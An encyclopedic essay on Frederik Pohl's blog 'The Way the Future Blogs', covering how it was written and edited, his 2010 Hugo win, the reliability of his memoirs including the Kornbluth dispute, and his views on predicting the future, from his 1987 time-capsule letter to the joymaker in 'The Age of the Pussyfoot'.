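# Frederik Pohl's blog "The Way the Future Blogs" and its views on technology

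## How the blog began and how it was written

The American science fiction writer and editor Frederik Pohl (1919–2013) started his blog, *The Way the Future Blogs*, in January 2009, at the age of 89, and wrote for it until the day he died in September 2013. His posts mixed memories of other writers with comments on science and politics, and he won the 2010 Hugo Award for Best Fan Writer for them. Together with letters and interviews from the same years, the posts show what he thought about predicting the future and about freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them.

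Pohl had by then spent more than seventy years in science fiction. As a teenager in New York he joined fandom, the network of clubs, conventions and amateur magazines that readers of the genre were building in the 1930s, and became a member of the Futurians club. *Amazing Stories* printed his first published piece, a poem about the Moon, in 1937. According to the entry *Pohl, Frederik* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, he was editing two magazines at twenty, worked as a literary agent after the war, and edited *Galaxy* and *If* from late 1961 to mid-1969. *If* won three Hugos under him. With C. M. Kornbluth he wrote *The Space Merchants* (1953), a satire on advertising. *Gateway* (1977), which the Encyclopedia calls almost certainly his best novel, won the Hugo, the Nebula and the John W. Campbell Memorial Award. The blog might not have existed without a lesser book, *The Last Theorem*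 (2008), which he wrote with Arthur C. Clarke.

### From WordStar to e-mail

Pohl wrote about the future for a living but was slow to adopt new technology. The best account of his habits is a notice by the blog team, the small group that edited his posts and kept the site running, reprinted as Amazing Stories' *NEWS SPECIAL from Frederik Pohl's The Way the Future Blogs*. He started out on manual typewriters. When he moved to a computer, he chose WordStar, an early word processor for personal computers, and kept using it long after most people had given it up. A team member named Dick had to get it running on newer machines. Pohl also resisted e-mail and the web.

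The novelist Robert J. Sawyer, who admired WordStar, listed other science fiction writers who kept using the DOS version, including George R. R. Martin and Arthur C. Clarke.

Clarke ended the arrangement. In a post that File 770, a news site for science fiction fans, quoted when the blog opened, Pohl wrote that Clarke had mentioned in a letter early in 2006 that he had signed contracts for several books he no longer expected to be able to write. Other authors had taken on most of them, but *The Last Theorem* still needed someone, and Pohl took the hint. Pohl lived in a suburb of Chicago, and Clarke, as Pohl wrote in a post that Boing Boing reproduced, had given up ever leaving Sri Lanka. By the turn of the millennium they were in touch only through occasional letters and phone calls, which was too little contact for writing a novel together.

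The blog team attributed the change to Pohl's collaboration with Clarke, which forced him onto a more modern word processor. They said he also finally accepted e-mail and the web, "to a point". If Clarke was a WordStar user, the pressure probably came more from the distance between the two men than from Clarke's taste in software. The timing was lucky for the blog, because Pohl was still refusing e-mail in 2005.

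### The start, and Pohl's age

Jim Frenkel, one of Pohl's editors, proposed the blog. According to the team's account in Amazing Stories, he coaxed Pohl to start one "like that new young guy". The team did not name the young guy, but the obvious guess is John Scalzi, a novelist who had won a Hugo for his own blog the summer before.

Pohl gave a slightly different but compatible account. In a passage that a reader copied into the comments under File 770's *2010 Hugo Voting Statistics Posted*, he listed two reasons. The first, which fits Frenkel's account, was that an editor had been pressing him to do something of the kind for publicity. The second, which "tipped the scales", was that he had been thinking of either expanding his 1978 memoir, *The Way the Future Was*, or writing a sequel to it. This explains why the blog's title plays on the memoir's and why so many of the posts are autobiographical.

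Pohl's blog began in January 2009. Boing Boing announced it on 20 January, and *Frederick Pohl Blog* (2009), a short notice on another science fiction writer's site, followed a day later. Both notices give Pohl's age as 89, but Fancyclopedia's *The Way the Future Blogs*, an entry in a fan-maintained encyclopedia, says he launched the blog in 2009 "when he was 90 years old". The notices are correct, since Pohl was born on 26 November 1919 and did not turn 90 until ten months after the launch.

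### How a post got made

Pohl could type with only one hand, probably because of compressed nerves in his neck. A commenter under *Frederick Pohl Blog* quoted a passage, apparently by Pohl, which said that his vertebrae were crushing the nerves, so signals no longer reached the muscles, which were wasting from lack of use. His one-handed typing left errors in his copy, and he did not want to learn how blogging software worked.

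Leah Zeldes took over that side. According to her own biography, she had been a fan since 1973 and learned to write in fanzines, fans' amateur magazines, before becoming an award-winning journalist and professional blogger. The others on the team were Pohl's wife, the academic Elizabeth Anne Hull, known as Betty; Cathy Pizarro, whom Fancyclopedia's *Frederik Pohl* identifies as Pohl's stepdaughter; and Dick Smith, the Dick who had kept WordStar working.

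In principle, Pohl wrote a post and e-mailed it to Zeldes, a journalist. She copyedited it, checked the facts, formatted it for WordPress (the program that ran the site), added links and pictures, and published it. The published posts are therefore Pohl's text as edited by Zeldes, and the links and pictures are generally hers.

In practice drafts went missing at nearly every stage before they reached her. The team's account in Amazing Stories is frank about this, and rather fond:

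- Pohl seldom used folders. Blog posts, fiction and letters all went into "My Documents", often under whatever name Microsoft Word suggested, and he then forgot the names.
- Once he had written something he lost interest in it and moved on. Some finished posts he never passed along at all.
- He found attaching files tedious, so he let them pile up and later had Pizarro send a batch. Sometimes the names he gave her matched nothing on the disk. She was good at searching, but there were documents she never found.
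- He deleted some files by accident, and Smith had to recover what he could with special tools.

When a draft stayed on Pohl's computer, the team could not tell whether he thought it needed more work, had forgotten it, or believed he had already sent it. The difference matters to anyone who wants to treat the text as his considered view.

Even while Pohl was alive, posts did not necessarily appear in the order he wrote them. He saved up drafts and sent them in batches, so a post could wait some time before Zeldes received it.

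### The 2010 Hugo

The Hugos are the awards of the World Science Fiction Convention, or Worldcon, whose members nominate and vote. Best Fan Writer goes to a person for a year's work, not for a single piece. According to The Hugo Awards' *Hugo Award Categories*, voters may consider writing in fanzines, semi-professional magazines, mailing lists and blogs, but not in professional publications. A professional novelist can win, but only for fan writing.

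Each Hugo is dated by the year of its ceremony but honours work from the previous calendar year. The Hugo Awards (2010) announced Pohl's win at that September's Worldcon in Melbourne, so the prize was officially for what he had written in 2009, the blog's first year, and not for his earlier work on *Gateway* and *Galaxy*.

Scalzi had made this sort of win easier to imagine. He started his blog, *Whatever*, in 1998, well before his first novel reached bookstores. In 2007 he lost Best Fan Writer by one vote to David Langford, who had won it every year since 1989. In 2008, File 770 reported, Scalzi started with 190 first-place votes and won easily. He told File 770's *A Fan Writer Footnote* that he spent the next nominating season urging his readers to pick other people. He was not a finalist in 2009.

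How much this changed is disputed. Mike Glyer argued in 2014 in File 770, which he edits, that Scalzi had shifted the whole culture of the award by telling his followers he was eligible, and that later wins by professionals were "just engineering". Scalzi had already answered a version of this in the comments under File 770's *Overserved at The Drink Tank?*, where he pointed out that the earlier winners Wilson Tucker, Terry Carr and Bob Shaw had all published novels before they won. Scalzi seems to be right about the history. The 2008 award was newer in that voters gave it to a professional for a personal website, and Pohl had such a website a year later.

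James Nicoll, a well-known online commentator on science fiction, first suggested nominating Pohl and pointed out that the blog was eligible. The novelist Jo Walton announced that she would nominate it, and File 770's *Shy, Retiring John Scalzi* reported the news with some scepticism. On the eve of the deadline, Glyer objected in File 770 that a famous author on the ballot takes the place of someone known only for a fanzine or a blog, though he did not doubt that Pohl was a fan or that the blog was fan writing. Nicoll, who was still campaigning for Pohl that day, later appeared on the final ballot himself and lost to Pohl.

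Taral Wayne, a fan writer and artist, made a sharper complaint after the result. Citing Pohl's own statement about the memoir, he argued that if the blog was a rough draft for a book Pohl meant to sell, it was professional work and should not have been in the category. Scalzi replied that the rules had never taken a writer's intentions into account, that the site carried no advertising except for Pohl's own books, and that nobody had yet turned the posts into a book. Wayne was right that Pohl planned a book, since after Pohl's death Zeldes found insertions for an expanded memoir on his computer, along with material for the sequel. But eligibility depends on where the writing appeared, and in 2009 it had appeared on a free website. Glyer came round to liking the winner. He had known many of Pohl's stories since he was young, and realised that newer fans were hearing them for the first time.

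When he was nominated, Pohl said he "couldn't be more pleased". Yet the biographies on his two websites continued to credit him with six Hugos, although the fan award brought his total to seven. Glyer later took the omission as a sign that professionals do not much value the prize, but one of Glyer's readers suggested that Pohl had never updated the page. That seems more likely, given how Pohl kept his files.

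### After September 2013

Pohl died on 2 September 2013. McCann (2013), in *Science Fiction writer Frederik Pohl dead at 93*, reported that he had suffered breathing problems at home and died in hospital. In *Grand Master*, a tribute on the novelist Walter Jon Williams's site, wjw (2013) wrote that Pohl's last post came only hours before his death.

About three months later, the team announced that Zeldes was opening every file on Pohl's computer and had found hundreds of pieces he had meant for the site. Some were blog entries that had never reached her, and others were much older articles typed on paper. In his last months, Pohl had gone through his old work with Zeldes, some of it already published elsewhere, and had set aside a big stack to share. Someone had to scan these pages, convert them to text and edit them, so the team warned that they would take a while to appear. Hull also planned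 to write regularly for the blog again, and Zeldes expected to contribute now and then.

Anyone who quotes the blog has to allow for a gap between when Pohl wrote a post and the date on it, which is when the team published it. For a post from 2010, the gap is probably small, perhaps the time it took for a batch to go out. For one from 2014, it could be a few months or several decades, so a remark about computers posted that year might date from when Pohl used e-mail or from when he used a typewriter.

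The two kinds of leftover also deserve different weight. Pohl picked out the typewritten articles himself in 2013, so he evidently still thought them worth reading, even if he might have wanted to change parts of them by then. The stray blog entries are recent, written in 2009 or later, but some may be drafts he had decided against. The safest way to date either kind is by what the text mentions, such as an event, a price, a device or a person Pohl writes of as living. If a piece had already appeared in print, the original publication settles its date. The byline is worth checking first on anything posted after September 2013, since the author may be Hull or Zeldes.

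## What the blog says about science fiction's past, and how reliable it is

Most of the blog was memoir, with posts usually about one person Pohl had known. After seventy years in the field, he had known nearly everyone in it. In January 2010 he described how Isaac Asimov first found other fans through the Science Fiction League, a correspondence club that the publisher Hugo Gernsback had started to sell more copies of *Wonder Stories*. A fan blogger copied the passage into *Pohl on Asimov* (2010). Another post, which File 770's *The Better Editor?* recommended, explained how Pohl, as Hal Clement's agent, persuaded John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, to accept the novel *Mission of Gravity* after first rejecting it. Pohl also wrote a tribute to Robert Ettinger, who started the movement to freeze the dead.

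When Jack Vance died in 2013, Pohl remembered buying *The Dragon Masters* for *Galaxy* in the early 1960s. Cadenhead's *Frederik Pohl Remembers Jack Vance* quotes a passage in which Pohl gives his own instructions for the illustrations as direct speech, though nobody remembers a conversation that exactly after half a century. This storyteller's habit does no harm there, but by 2009 few people were left who could correct him on more important matters. His accounts of Arthur C. Clarke, the founding of *Astounding* and the writer C. M. Kornbluth can be compared with others.

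### Clarke's hint

The blog's first substantial entry was the essay "Sir Arthur and I". *Book Review* (2009), a reader's post about *The Last Theorem*, calls it the pilot. Pohl had not written it for the blog. The entry *Sir Arthur and I* on the bibliographic site Author Wars lists it in the October 2008 issue of *Locus*, the field's trade magazine, about seven months after Clarke's death.

Pohl dated his first meeting with Arthur C. Clarke to the 1950s, when Pohl belonged to the Hydra Club, a social club for New York's science fiction professionals. Clarke often visited the city and usually stayed at the Chelsea Hotel on West 23rd Street. In the extract that Boing Boing printed, Pohl says he would join Clarke for dinner or a drink at his publisher's expense, because he was an editor then and wanted as much of Clarke's work as he could get. He may be mixing memories from different decades.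 Pohl edited some anthologies in the 1950s but did not take over *Galaxy* until late 1961, so many of those dinners probably took place well after they first met.

He was more exact about the novel, *The Last Theorem*. He answered Clarke's 2006 letter about it with "Barkis is probably willin'", which File 770 quoted. Barkis is the carrier in *David Copperfield* who proposes marriage by sending a message through a child. So Pohl volunteered after a hint from Clarke. But in April 2007 Pohl had told the news service SCI FI Wire that Clarke asked him to collaborate (Adams, 2007, *Pohl Works With Clarke's Theorem*).

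The two versions are close enough that both could be true. If they differ, the essay is better evidence. A news item has to be short, while the essay includes Pohl's own reply and says that he volunteered, which is slightly less flattering than being asked. Clarke could no longer comment when the essay appeared, but the two letters would settle the point if anyone has kept them.

### The blank places on the cover sheet

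In November 2009 Pohl posted an account of how *Astounding* began. The first issue was dated January 1930, when he had just turned ten, so he must have learned the story from someone else. According to a summary in Geekerati Media's *Frederik Pohl Blogs About the Origins of Astounding (Now Analog) Magazine* (2009), he said that the publisher printed the covers for a line of pulp magazines together and needed one more title to avoid wasting money.

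Harry Bates, the magazine's first editor, had told the story at length in an essay for Alva Rogers's *A Requiem for Astounding* (1964). Bates thought the publisher, William Clayton, had thirteen pulps at the time. Every month the printer put all their covers on one large sheet of glossy paper with room for sixteen, which left three places blank.

Clayton was already paying for the blank paper, and printing extra covers would add very little press time, so the cover of a fourteenth magazine would cost him almost nothing. The magazine's sales would also pay a share of the firm's general overheads, so Clayton would gain even if they only reached the usual break-even point. He would not have to pay another editor, at least for a while, because he could add the job to Bates's existing one.

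This explains why Clayton wanted another magazine, but not why he chose science fiction. The company's controller had proposed historical adventure stories, under the title *Torchlights of History*. Bates was appalled, since he expected to have to find the stories himself. Clayton gave him an hour or so to think it over. Bates remembered *Amazing Stories*, which he had once bought and thought dreadful, and the next morning he suggested a better-written rival. Clayton agreed at once, but Bates soon found that science fiction writers were even harder to find. If Bates is right, *Astounding* came about as much because he wanted to avoid a hard assignment as because of the price of paper. Under Clayton the magazine never made a profit, though it nearly broke even in most months.

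Bates's account has weaknesses too. He was writing about 35 years later, and he inferred what Clayton thought about the free paper. Two other Clayton editors, Harold Hersey and Douglas Dold, also claimed the idea for the magazine. Fancyclopedia's *Astounding Science Fiction* reports Hersey's statement that he discussed such a magazine with Clayton, and places the talks in 1928, when Hersey was supposedly still on the staff, but Bates wrote that Hersey had left in the autumn of 1927. Bates acknowledged that both men might have suggested something similar to Clayton before he did.

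Pohl may have repeated a simpler version of the story that fans and editors had been passing around. Bates counted three empty places, but Fancyclopedia and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Astounding Science-Fiction* both mention only one, and in the summary of Pohl's post the publisher also needs one more title. Pohl was editing pulps himself by 1940 and could have heard this version almost anywhere. He understood the trade well enough to explain why the story made sense, but Bates is the better source for what happened in Clayton's office.

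### The quarrel over Cyril Kornbluth

Kornbluth (1923–1958), a Futurian like Pohl, co-wrote *The Space Merchants* with him. He died at 34, and for half a century most of what readers knew about him came from Pohl. In 2010 the critic and fiction writer Mark Rich published a biography of him. The publisher's page, McFarland's *C.M. Kornbluth*, lists it at 451 pages with notes and a bibliography. The first reviews were warm. *Very nice review for Mark from Analog* (2010) quotes the magazine's reviewer, who found the book very detailed yet highly readable. The writer Jamie Todd Rubin also recommended it highly in *A review of C. M. Kornbluth by Mark Rich (4-stars)* (2010), but its harsh portrait of Pohl surprised him.

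Rich later restated his main charges in the Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Mark Rich* (2020) and in a long essay, *The Events Leading Down to Biography* (2023):

- The teenage Kornbluth wrote stories to Pohl's outlines, and Pohl kept sixty per cent of the money.
- Kornbluth wrote almost all of *Gravy Planet*, the magazine serial that became *The Space Merchants*, to rescue Pohl, whose literary agency was failing and who faced jail over his debts.
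- After Kornbluth died, Pohl took over a memorial book that the writer Phil Klass was planning for the benefit of the widow and children, and made money from it.
- Pohl turned short pieces that Kornbluth had finished into "collaborations". One of them, "The Meeting" (1972), won a Hugo as their joint work.

Pohl began posting about Rich's biography in November 2010, while he was reading it. Rubin's *Frederik Pohl v. Mark Rich* (2010) reports that on November 18 Pohl published an exchange in which he proposed to rebut much of what the book said about him, and Rich replied that he was pleased Pohl would correct any mistakes. The anthologist Gardner Dozois wrote in 2011 that Pohl had vehemently denied many of Rich's "facts". Rich recalled Pohl addressing only one charge in particular, the one about the memorial book, and only briefly. Rich also said that Pohl never finished the biography, raised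 the possibility of a lawsuit in an e-mail, and used the words "forces of evil" in a link to a post about him.

Rich mostly kept quiet while Pohl was alive. After someone called him "the little Mark Rich creep", he answered in January 2011 with a mild note on the history of the word "creep". The note is now on the same page as *On the Upcoming Essay, "Writing Kornbluth"* (2023). He pointed out that his research had not been stealthy. He had announced his visit to Syracuse University in advance, read papers the university kept for researchers, and tracked down a smaller collection at Northern Illinois University.

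One of Rubin's readers made a better objection, that nobody can write a serious biography of an author without at least trying to interview a frequent co-author. Rich had tried. By his later account, Pohl had refused him once, and when he telephoned again he learned that Pohl was in hospital, so frail that the family feared for his life. Rich did not call back. He also thought Pohl's memory was unreliable and doubted that Pohl would tell him anything new. His tact is understandable, but Pohl was well enough to post a memoir of Kornbluth in April 2009, only months after Rich learned of the Syracuse papers, so it would have been worth sending him the questions by letter.

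Later reviews were less favorable. Patrick Casey, in the *SFRA Review* in 2012, complained that Rich's dislike of Pohl threatened to undermine the book, and that it ignored how long Pohl and Kornbluth had remained friends and partners. Rich answered that the letters showed a quarrelsome relationship that had completely broken down several times. He attributed much of the hostility to the book to Pohl's standing in the field. The timing partly supports him, since the good reviews in *Analog*, *Locus* and *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* all came before Pohl's posts. But Rubin had noticed the book's harshness in February, without prompting from Pohl.

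How far can documents decide any of this? They do best on the payments. Kornbluth kept a record of his submissions, with word counts and the money he received, and Klass worked out the percentages from a copy that Rich sent him. The record can't show what the two boys had agreed, or whether sixty per cent was too much for an outline and a sale. (It sounds like a lot.)

Klass's 1958 letter inviting contributions to the memorial book survives in at least two archives, so the plan was real. The account of how Pohl took it over relies more on what Klass told Rich half a century later. Kornbluth's agent was already sending out a story called "The Meeting", which is strong evidence that Kornbluth had written one, but it does not show how much of the published text is his. Rich himself says that Pohl "perhaps added" to these pieces, and he believes that a house fire after Kornbluth's death destroyed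 most of the manuscripts.

The *Gravy Planet* story is the weakest of the four. Klass told Rich that Pohl went down on his knees to Kornbluth at the Pohls' house in New Jersey. Klass was not there but heard this from Judith Merril, who was Pohl's wife at the time and later fought him for custody of their daughter. When Rich asked Merril in the 1990s why Kornbluth had teamed up with Pohl, she said they were old friends. Katherine MacLean, who was staying in the house, did remember the debts and the danger of jail, and her memory is stronger evidence.

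None of this establishes who wrote what, though. In the usual account, which Strange Horizons follows, Pohl wrote the first third of the novel, Kornbluth wrote the second, and both wrote the last. Rich agrees that Pohl had written a beginning. Settling the rest would require drafts, or letters from 1951 and 1952 that discuss them. As for the friendship, Rich himself records that the Kornbluths took Pohl's side in the custody case, which is hard to reconcile with a purely exploitative partnership.

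### What Pohl saw and what he was told

Pohl's memoir *Cyril* (2009), posted nineteen months before the quarrel, contains several kinds of testimony. The best of it concerns things he did himself. He and Kornbluth, who was about fourteen, found a handbook of verse forms and decided to write one poem of each kind. They managed a villanelle, a sestina and two sonnets, but gave up on the chant royal. Probably nobody else could have told that story, and Pohl had nothing to gain by inventing it.

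Pohl sometimes made mistakes even about events he was present for. Rich noticed two in his 1978 memoir's account of how the organisers of the first Worldcon turned him and his friends away. Pohl wrote that this happened at Bahai Hall, when it was Caravan Hall, and he left Kornbluth off the list of those excluded. He was in his fifties when he wrote the memoir, so old age doesn't explain the errors. He meant the blog to help him expand the same memoir, so the posts are worth checking for the same mistakes.

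Pohl also wrote in *Cyril* that Kornbluth rarely revised. Rich told the Science Fiction Book Club that Kornbluth at his best wrote a little each day and revised carefully, though he could work in bursts. Perhaps Pohl mainly saw the bursts because he was collaborating with Kornbluth on deadline.

Pohl did not serve with Kornbluth, so his account of Kornbluth's war is secondhand. He wrote that the Army took Kornbluth out of a safe cannon-repair shop, sent him to college, then abolished the college programme and put him in the infantry in time for the Battle of the Bulge. Strange Horizons repeats part of this story but relies on Pohl, so it is not independent confirmation. Rich, who had Klass's wartime memories to draw on, independently places Kornbluth in the battle, with a machine gun and a strained heart.

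Pohl correctly wrote that Kornbluth died of a heart attack in early spring 1958. He also wrote that Kornbluth was already working as an assistant editor on *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, whereas the Library of America's *Frederik Pohl & C. M. Kornbluth* describes him as preparing to become its consulting editor. Pohl remembered that a submission by Fritz Leiber had delighted Kornbluth, and this detail favours Pohl's version.

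The post is least useful on the matters Rich raised. Pohl didn't mention any of the books he and Kornbluth wrote together, or how they divided the money. He said that Kornbluth got testy when editors meddled with his stories, and named Horace Gold of *Galaxy* as the worst, but Rich names Pohl as a meddler too. Elsewhere Pohl called plotting Kornbluth's "only real weakness". The novelist Andrew Fox tested this against Kornbluth's solo novel *The Syndic* and found it about right. Pohl may well be right, but he supplied the outlines and would be likely to think so. A payment record or letter from the time should outweigh anything he posted sixty years later about his own credit or money.

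## What Pohl thought prediction could do

In 1987 Pohl wrote a letter to the people who would open a time capsule 25 years later. More than a dozen people contributed letters, including Isaac Asimov and Orson Scott Card. The organisers displayed them in April 2012 at a Los Angeles awards ceremony for science fiction writers and illustrators. The Church of Scientology was behind the project, which Pohl thought "either immaterial or very much not", depending on one's opinion of the Church's founder, L. Ron Hubbard. Gizmodo's *RIP Sci-Fi Author Frederik Pohl* printed Pohl's letter in full the day after he died.

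### A bet he could not lose

Pohl began with cold reading, in which a stage psychic seems to know a stranger's life by saying things that are likely to fit. He wrote that he had never tried it but thought he could do it for his readers. He guessed that they lived at peace, under something like a World Court with the power to enforce its decisions. They had almost no weapons, and with no armies to pay for, the average person lived like a millionaire of 1987. He also guessed that they could expect to live for almost a century. Machines did the heavy industry, mining and large-scale farming, and most human work was creative. Space exploration was speeding up, the forests and farmland were recovering, and the air and water were clean.

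He then admitted that all the evidence was against him. The United States was bankrupting itself on weapons and arming terrorists around the world, its opponents had weapons and terrorists too, and the most likely result was an all-out nuclear war. He was betting recklessly against the odds, but he did not see how he could lose, because if the war came, there would probably be nobody left to read the letter.

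Suppose, for illustration, that in 1987 the chance of utopia was 10% and the chance of destruction was 90%, and that destruction would leave no readers. Anyone reading the letter in 2012 must then be living in utopia, even though its chance in 1987 was only 10% and Pohl had no special knowledge of the future.

If utopia stays at 10% but the world has a 30% chance of muddling through, with wars and poverty but no catastrophe, that leaves 60% for destruction by nuclear war. Readers exist only in the first two futures, which together have a 40% chance, so a reader's chance of being in utopia is 10 divided by 40, or 25%. The answer would still be 25% if utopia had started at 1%, muddling through at 3% and destruction at 96%, because being alive rules out destruction but doesn't make utopia any more likely relative to muddling through.

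Pohl wrote that nobody was "likely" to be around, which allows for some survivors. If destruction had a 5% chance of leaving someone who found the capsule, the probability of utopia in the two-outcome version would fall from 100% to about 69%.

The bet depends on a selection effect, a bias that occurs when only some outcomes leave anyone able to observe them. Pohl made quite specific statements and relied on no one being alive to contradict him if he was wrong, whereas a psychic doing a cold reading makes vague ones that suit nearly everybody.

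Because of the same effect, the absence of nuclear war between 1987 and 2012 does not show that Pohl worried too much. Anyone looking back on those years must have survived them, whether the danger was 5% or 90%. The records of false alarms and near misses are a better guide to how large the danger was.

### What happened instead

When Gizmodo's writer e-mailed him in 2012, Pohl had forgotten the letter. He said he hadn't taken it very seriously. He agreed that he had been hedging, as cold readers do, but said he had also meant the letter as "a kind of moral lesson". Still, he did expect the world to end up either peaceful and reasonable or wrecked by nuclear war. He thought he might have been right if the Supreme Court had not decided the 2000 presidential election. In his view, the decision put George W. Bush in office and led to "a couple of smaller wars" instead of peace or one big war.

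Pohl had left out the possibility that the world would muddle through, as it did. Blaming the Court does not repair his argument, because the world was already muddling through in 1987. Smaller wars were going on, and he complained in the letter about the arms that America was sending to terrorists. Perhaps he thought that a world with so many nuclear weapons could not go on like that for long, in which case 25 years may have been too short a test.

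His specific claims did not do well as a description of 2012:

- **Peace and weapons.** The International Court of Justice still had no means of enforcing its own judgments. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated the year's military spending at about $1.75 trillion. Nuclear arsenals had shrunk a great deal, from around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to fewer than 20,000, but nobody could call that a world almost without weapons.
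- **Long life.** Life expectancy was about 70 years worldwide, just under 79 in the United States and about 83 in Japan.
- **Machines and work.** In America this was half right. Farming accounted for less than 2% of jobs and manufacturing for about 9%. But the largest occupations were retail salesperson, cashier and fast-food worker, which is hardly the creative work Pohl had in mind. Elsewhere he was further off. Roughly a third of the world's workers were still in agriculture, and nearly 1,400 people died in China's coal mines that year.
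- **Space.** Robot probes and orbiting telescopes had done about as well as he hoped. There were no colonies, and nobody had travelled beyond low Earth orbit since 1972.

Pohl's claim about work resembles an older forecast that had already failed. Rejeski and Olson recall in *Has Futurism Failed?*, a history of professional forecasting, that the sociologist Daniel Bell and others expected automation to produce a "leisure society". By about 1980 critics were asking what had become of it. Pohl promised better jobs rather than fewer hours, but in both cases the machines arrived without the expected social change.

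### Luck and warnings

Pohl had doubted the value of prediction long before he wrote the letter. In his 1970s lecture *The Ideas In Science Fiction*, he said that accurate predictions in the genre were mostly luck. Writers had described tens of thousands of inventions, so it would be remarkable if none had come true. As far as he knew, nobody had ever calculated what share of the predictions were right. The critic Gary Westfahl later made the same point in Locus, noting that the law of averages also keeps psychics in business. He still thought that a careful study of science fiction's old predictions might help with new ones.

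Late in 2008, a few weeks before the blog began, an interviewer for Vice tried to credit Pohl with predicting the events of 2001 in his novel *Heechee Rendezvous*. In the novel, terrorists spread fear through people's minds, a ship releases anthrax spores and a spaceship crashes into a building. Pohl declined the credit, saying that if he had ever predicted anything, it was an accident.

His other objection in the lecture was that a perfect prediction would be useless. Suppose a fortune-teller reads your tea leaves and tells you that a truck will kill you as you leave the shop. The warning helps only if you can still avoid the truck, in which case the prediction was not perfect. Pohl concluded that a useful prediction has to be either unreliable, so that people can prove it wrong, or incomplete, so that it leaves them something to decide.

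Pohl's argument holds up if it is about predictions that include what the listener will do. A perfectly reliable forecast of rain is still useful, but it leaves open whether you take an umbrella, so it is an incomplete prediction in Pohl's sense and not a counterexample.

Pohl preferred to think of science fiction as a mail-order catalogue of possible futures. Readers could make a shopping list of the ones they wanted and try to bring them about. They could also see what to avoid. He compared books like *Brave New World* to a dentist telling you that you will lose a tooth if he doesn't fill it. In Locus' *Chasing Science* (2000), he said a writer produces such futures by taking the present world apart, throwing away some of its components, plugging in different ones and starting it up to see what happens.

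*The Space Merchants*, in which advertising controls nearly everything people do, shows how hard it is to judge whether a warning was right. Pohl admitted in the lecture that he could not really say advertising had moved far towards that point, but some of the novel's background details had come true, including filters worn against dirty air, overpopulation and the ruin of fresh water. He thought the book had lasted partly because its central danger had not yet arrived. That may be so, but it makes the warning almost impossible to prove wrong, because if the danger doesn't come, readers can still say that they need to guard against it.

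By 2008 Pohl was putting this more briefly. He told Vice that nobody can predict the future and that "All you can do is invent it." The physicist Dennis Gabor had said much the same in the 1960s. Pohl's example was the Moon landing, which happened in 1969 because John F. Kennedy had decided on it, though Pohl conceded that people would probably have got there eventually. That concession weakens the slogan a little, because a forecaster in 1955 could reasonably have predicted a Moon landing and been wrong mainly about the date.

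### The Delphi method

Pohl also knew something about professional forecasters from his involvement with the World Future Society, an American association for the study of the future. He told Vice that its members had some interesting and well-thought-out ideas, but none of them succeeded.

One of the best-known techniques in that field is the Delphi method, which collects the opinions of experts without bringing them together. A coordinator might ask twenty engineers in what year robots will do most of the world's mining. They reply separately, and nobody learns who gave which answer. The coordinator then shows everyone the middle answer and the spread, and asks those with unusually early or late dates to explain them. The engineers read the explanations and answer again. This continues for several rounds, usually until the answers stop changing much.

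Anonymity keeps a famous or talkative expert from dominating the group and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. The extra rounds spread information that only one or two of the engineers may have had. But the engineers may also drift towards the middle because they dislike standing out, so close agreement in the final round doesn't necessarily mean the forecast is accurate.

Historians disagree by more than a decade about when it began. Rejeski and Olson say it was introduced in a 1964 study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND, a research institute set up to serve the US Air Force. Gordon and Helmer drew on more than 100 experts in fields such as space and weapons. Sackman, in a report for RAND, wrote that it originated there in the late 1940s. The two dates probably refer to different things, since RAND worked on military questions for years before its forecasting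 methods reached the public.

The science fiction podcaster Cobb (2010) interviewed Pohl on 30 January 2010 and listed "predicting the future using the Delphi Method" first among the topics they discussed. The list does not include Pohl's opinion of the method. Pohl's remark about the World Future Society does not establish his opinion either, because he did not mention Delphi there.

Pohl's argument about Kennedy suggests a limit to the Delphi method, whether or not he noted it himself. Experts can estimate how hard a Moon landing would be, but they can't report a decision a president has not yet made. Delphi should therefore work better for predicting what is technically possible than what governments will choose to do.

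In the 1970s Pohl had been friendlier to the forecasters. He said in the lecture that RAND and similar institutes were doing the same thing as science fiction writers, though the writers were better at foreseeing side effects. His example was the Sermon on the Mount. A man from RAND who heard it might, with luck, have foreseen St Peter's and perhaps the Crusades, but only a science fiction writer would have foreseen the Spanish Inquisition or Thursday night bingo at the local church.

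Pohl's later verdict that nothing had succeeded was too harsh, at least for the field as a whole. According to Rejeski and Olson, planners at Royal Dutch Shell used scenarios, or stories about several plausible futures, to prepare the company for trouble with Middle Eastern oil. Shell diversified its supplies before the embargo of 1973–74, and it was better prepared than its competitors when prices collapsed in the 1980s. The planners did not need a correct prediction, because they had a catalogue of possible futures and the company was willing to act on it, which is roughly what Pohl recommended.

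### The joymaker

The joymaker, from Pohl's novel *The Age of the Pussyfoot*, is the invention people most often cite as evidence of his foresight. It is a hand-held device, shaped a little like a sceptre, that people of the twenty-sixth century carry everywhere and talk to. Pohl describes it as a combined phone, credit card, alarm clock, library, secretary and small bar. It takes messages, orders meals and pays for them, and can find other people if they allow it. It also monitors its owner's heartbeat and dispenses drugs.

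A smartphone does nearly all of this, apart from the drugs and the drinks. Pohl also foresaw some of the consequences. He thought science fiction was good at predicting such side effects, and his have aged better than the joymaker's sceptre shape. His hero, Forrester, wakes with a quarter of a million dollars and thinks he is rich, but the joymaker charges him automatically for everything he asks for, and he doesn't notice the prices until he is nearly broke. Another character earns her living by trying out products and giving her reactions, which a computer uses to predict how well the products will sell.

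The technical design was less accurate. In a passage from the novel quoted in *Joymaker by Frederik Pohl from The Age of The Pussyfoot*, the device connects its owner to the city's central computing facilities, which everybody shares. Pohl got the idea from time-sharing, a 1960s system in which many people used one large computer through terminals. He made the terminal portable and gave it a voice, but kept the computer central. A modern phone has far more computing power than the machines that inspired him. The network it uses has no single centre, a feature that the Computer History Museum traces to the Arpanet, a research network that began in 1969. Phones now send a lot of their work to distant data centres, so Pohl's arrangement looks less dated than it did in the era of desktop computers.

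The plot depends on the central computer. When saboteurs gain control of it, every terminal in the city works against Forrester, and he cannot call for help.

In an afterword, Pohl doubted that the world of the novel was really five centuries away: "Perhaps not even five decades." To test that, one has to know when he wrote it, and the dates vary:

| Version | Date |
|---|---|
| Serial in *Galaxy* | Three parts, October 1965 to February 1966 |
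| Trident hardcover | 1968 in one bibliography, 1969 in others |
| Author's Note | 1968 |
| Ballantine paperback | October 1969 |

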